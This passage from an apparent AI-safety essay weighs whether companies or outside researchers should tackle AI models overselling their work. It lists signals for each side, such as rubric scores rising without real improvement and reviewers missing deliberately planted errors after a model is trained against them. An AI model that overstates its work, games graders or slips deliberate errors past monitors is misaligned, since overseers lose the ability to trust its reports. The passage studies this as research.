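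Greenblatt thinks this makes some oversight work less attractive to people concerned with safety. He would leave companies to fix the ordinary overselling in software work, and keep safety researchers on the conceptual work he recommended in 2025. He also thinks persuading companies to shift effort from making models more capable to making them less sloppy may be better than doing that work for them. He isn't very confident in this division of work, because a company might fail to fix even the problems that cost it money.

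### Observations that would favour each side

The case for leaving decomposition to capabilities teams would be stronger if methods built for products also worked on other tasks. For example, the reviewers a company uses on code might also find most of the errors outsiders had planted in alignment research, even after the company had trained a model against those reviewers. The case would also be stronger if the problems Greenblatt describes disappeared from conceptual work at about the same time as from software, without anyone working specifically on conceptual tasks.

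Outside work would look more valuable if rubric scores kept rising while experts who hadn't seen the rubrics found no improvement in the work being scored. It would also look more valuable if newer reviewers caught more accidental mistakes but no more deliberate ones, or if companies solved these problems for their own research and kept the methods private. Outsiders can check for the first two with commercially available models. They can't see the third directly, but they would have some reason to suspect it if a company's models suddenly became much better at hard-to-check work and the company published no explanation.
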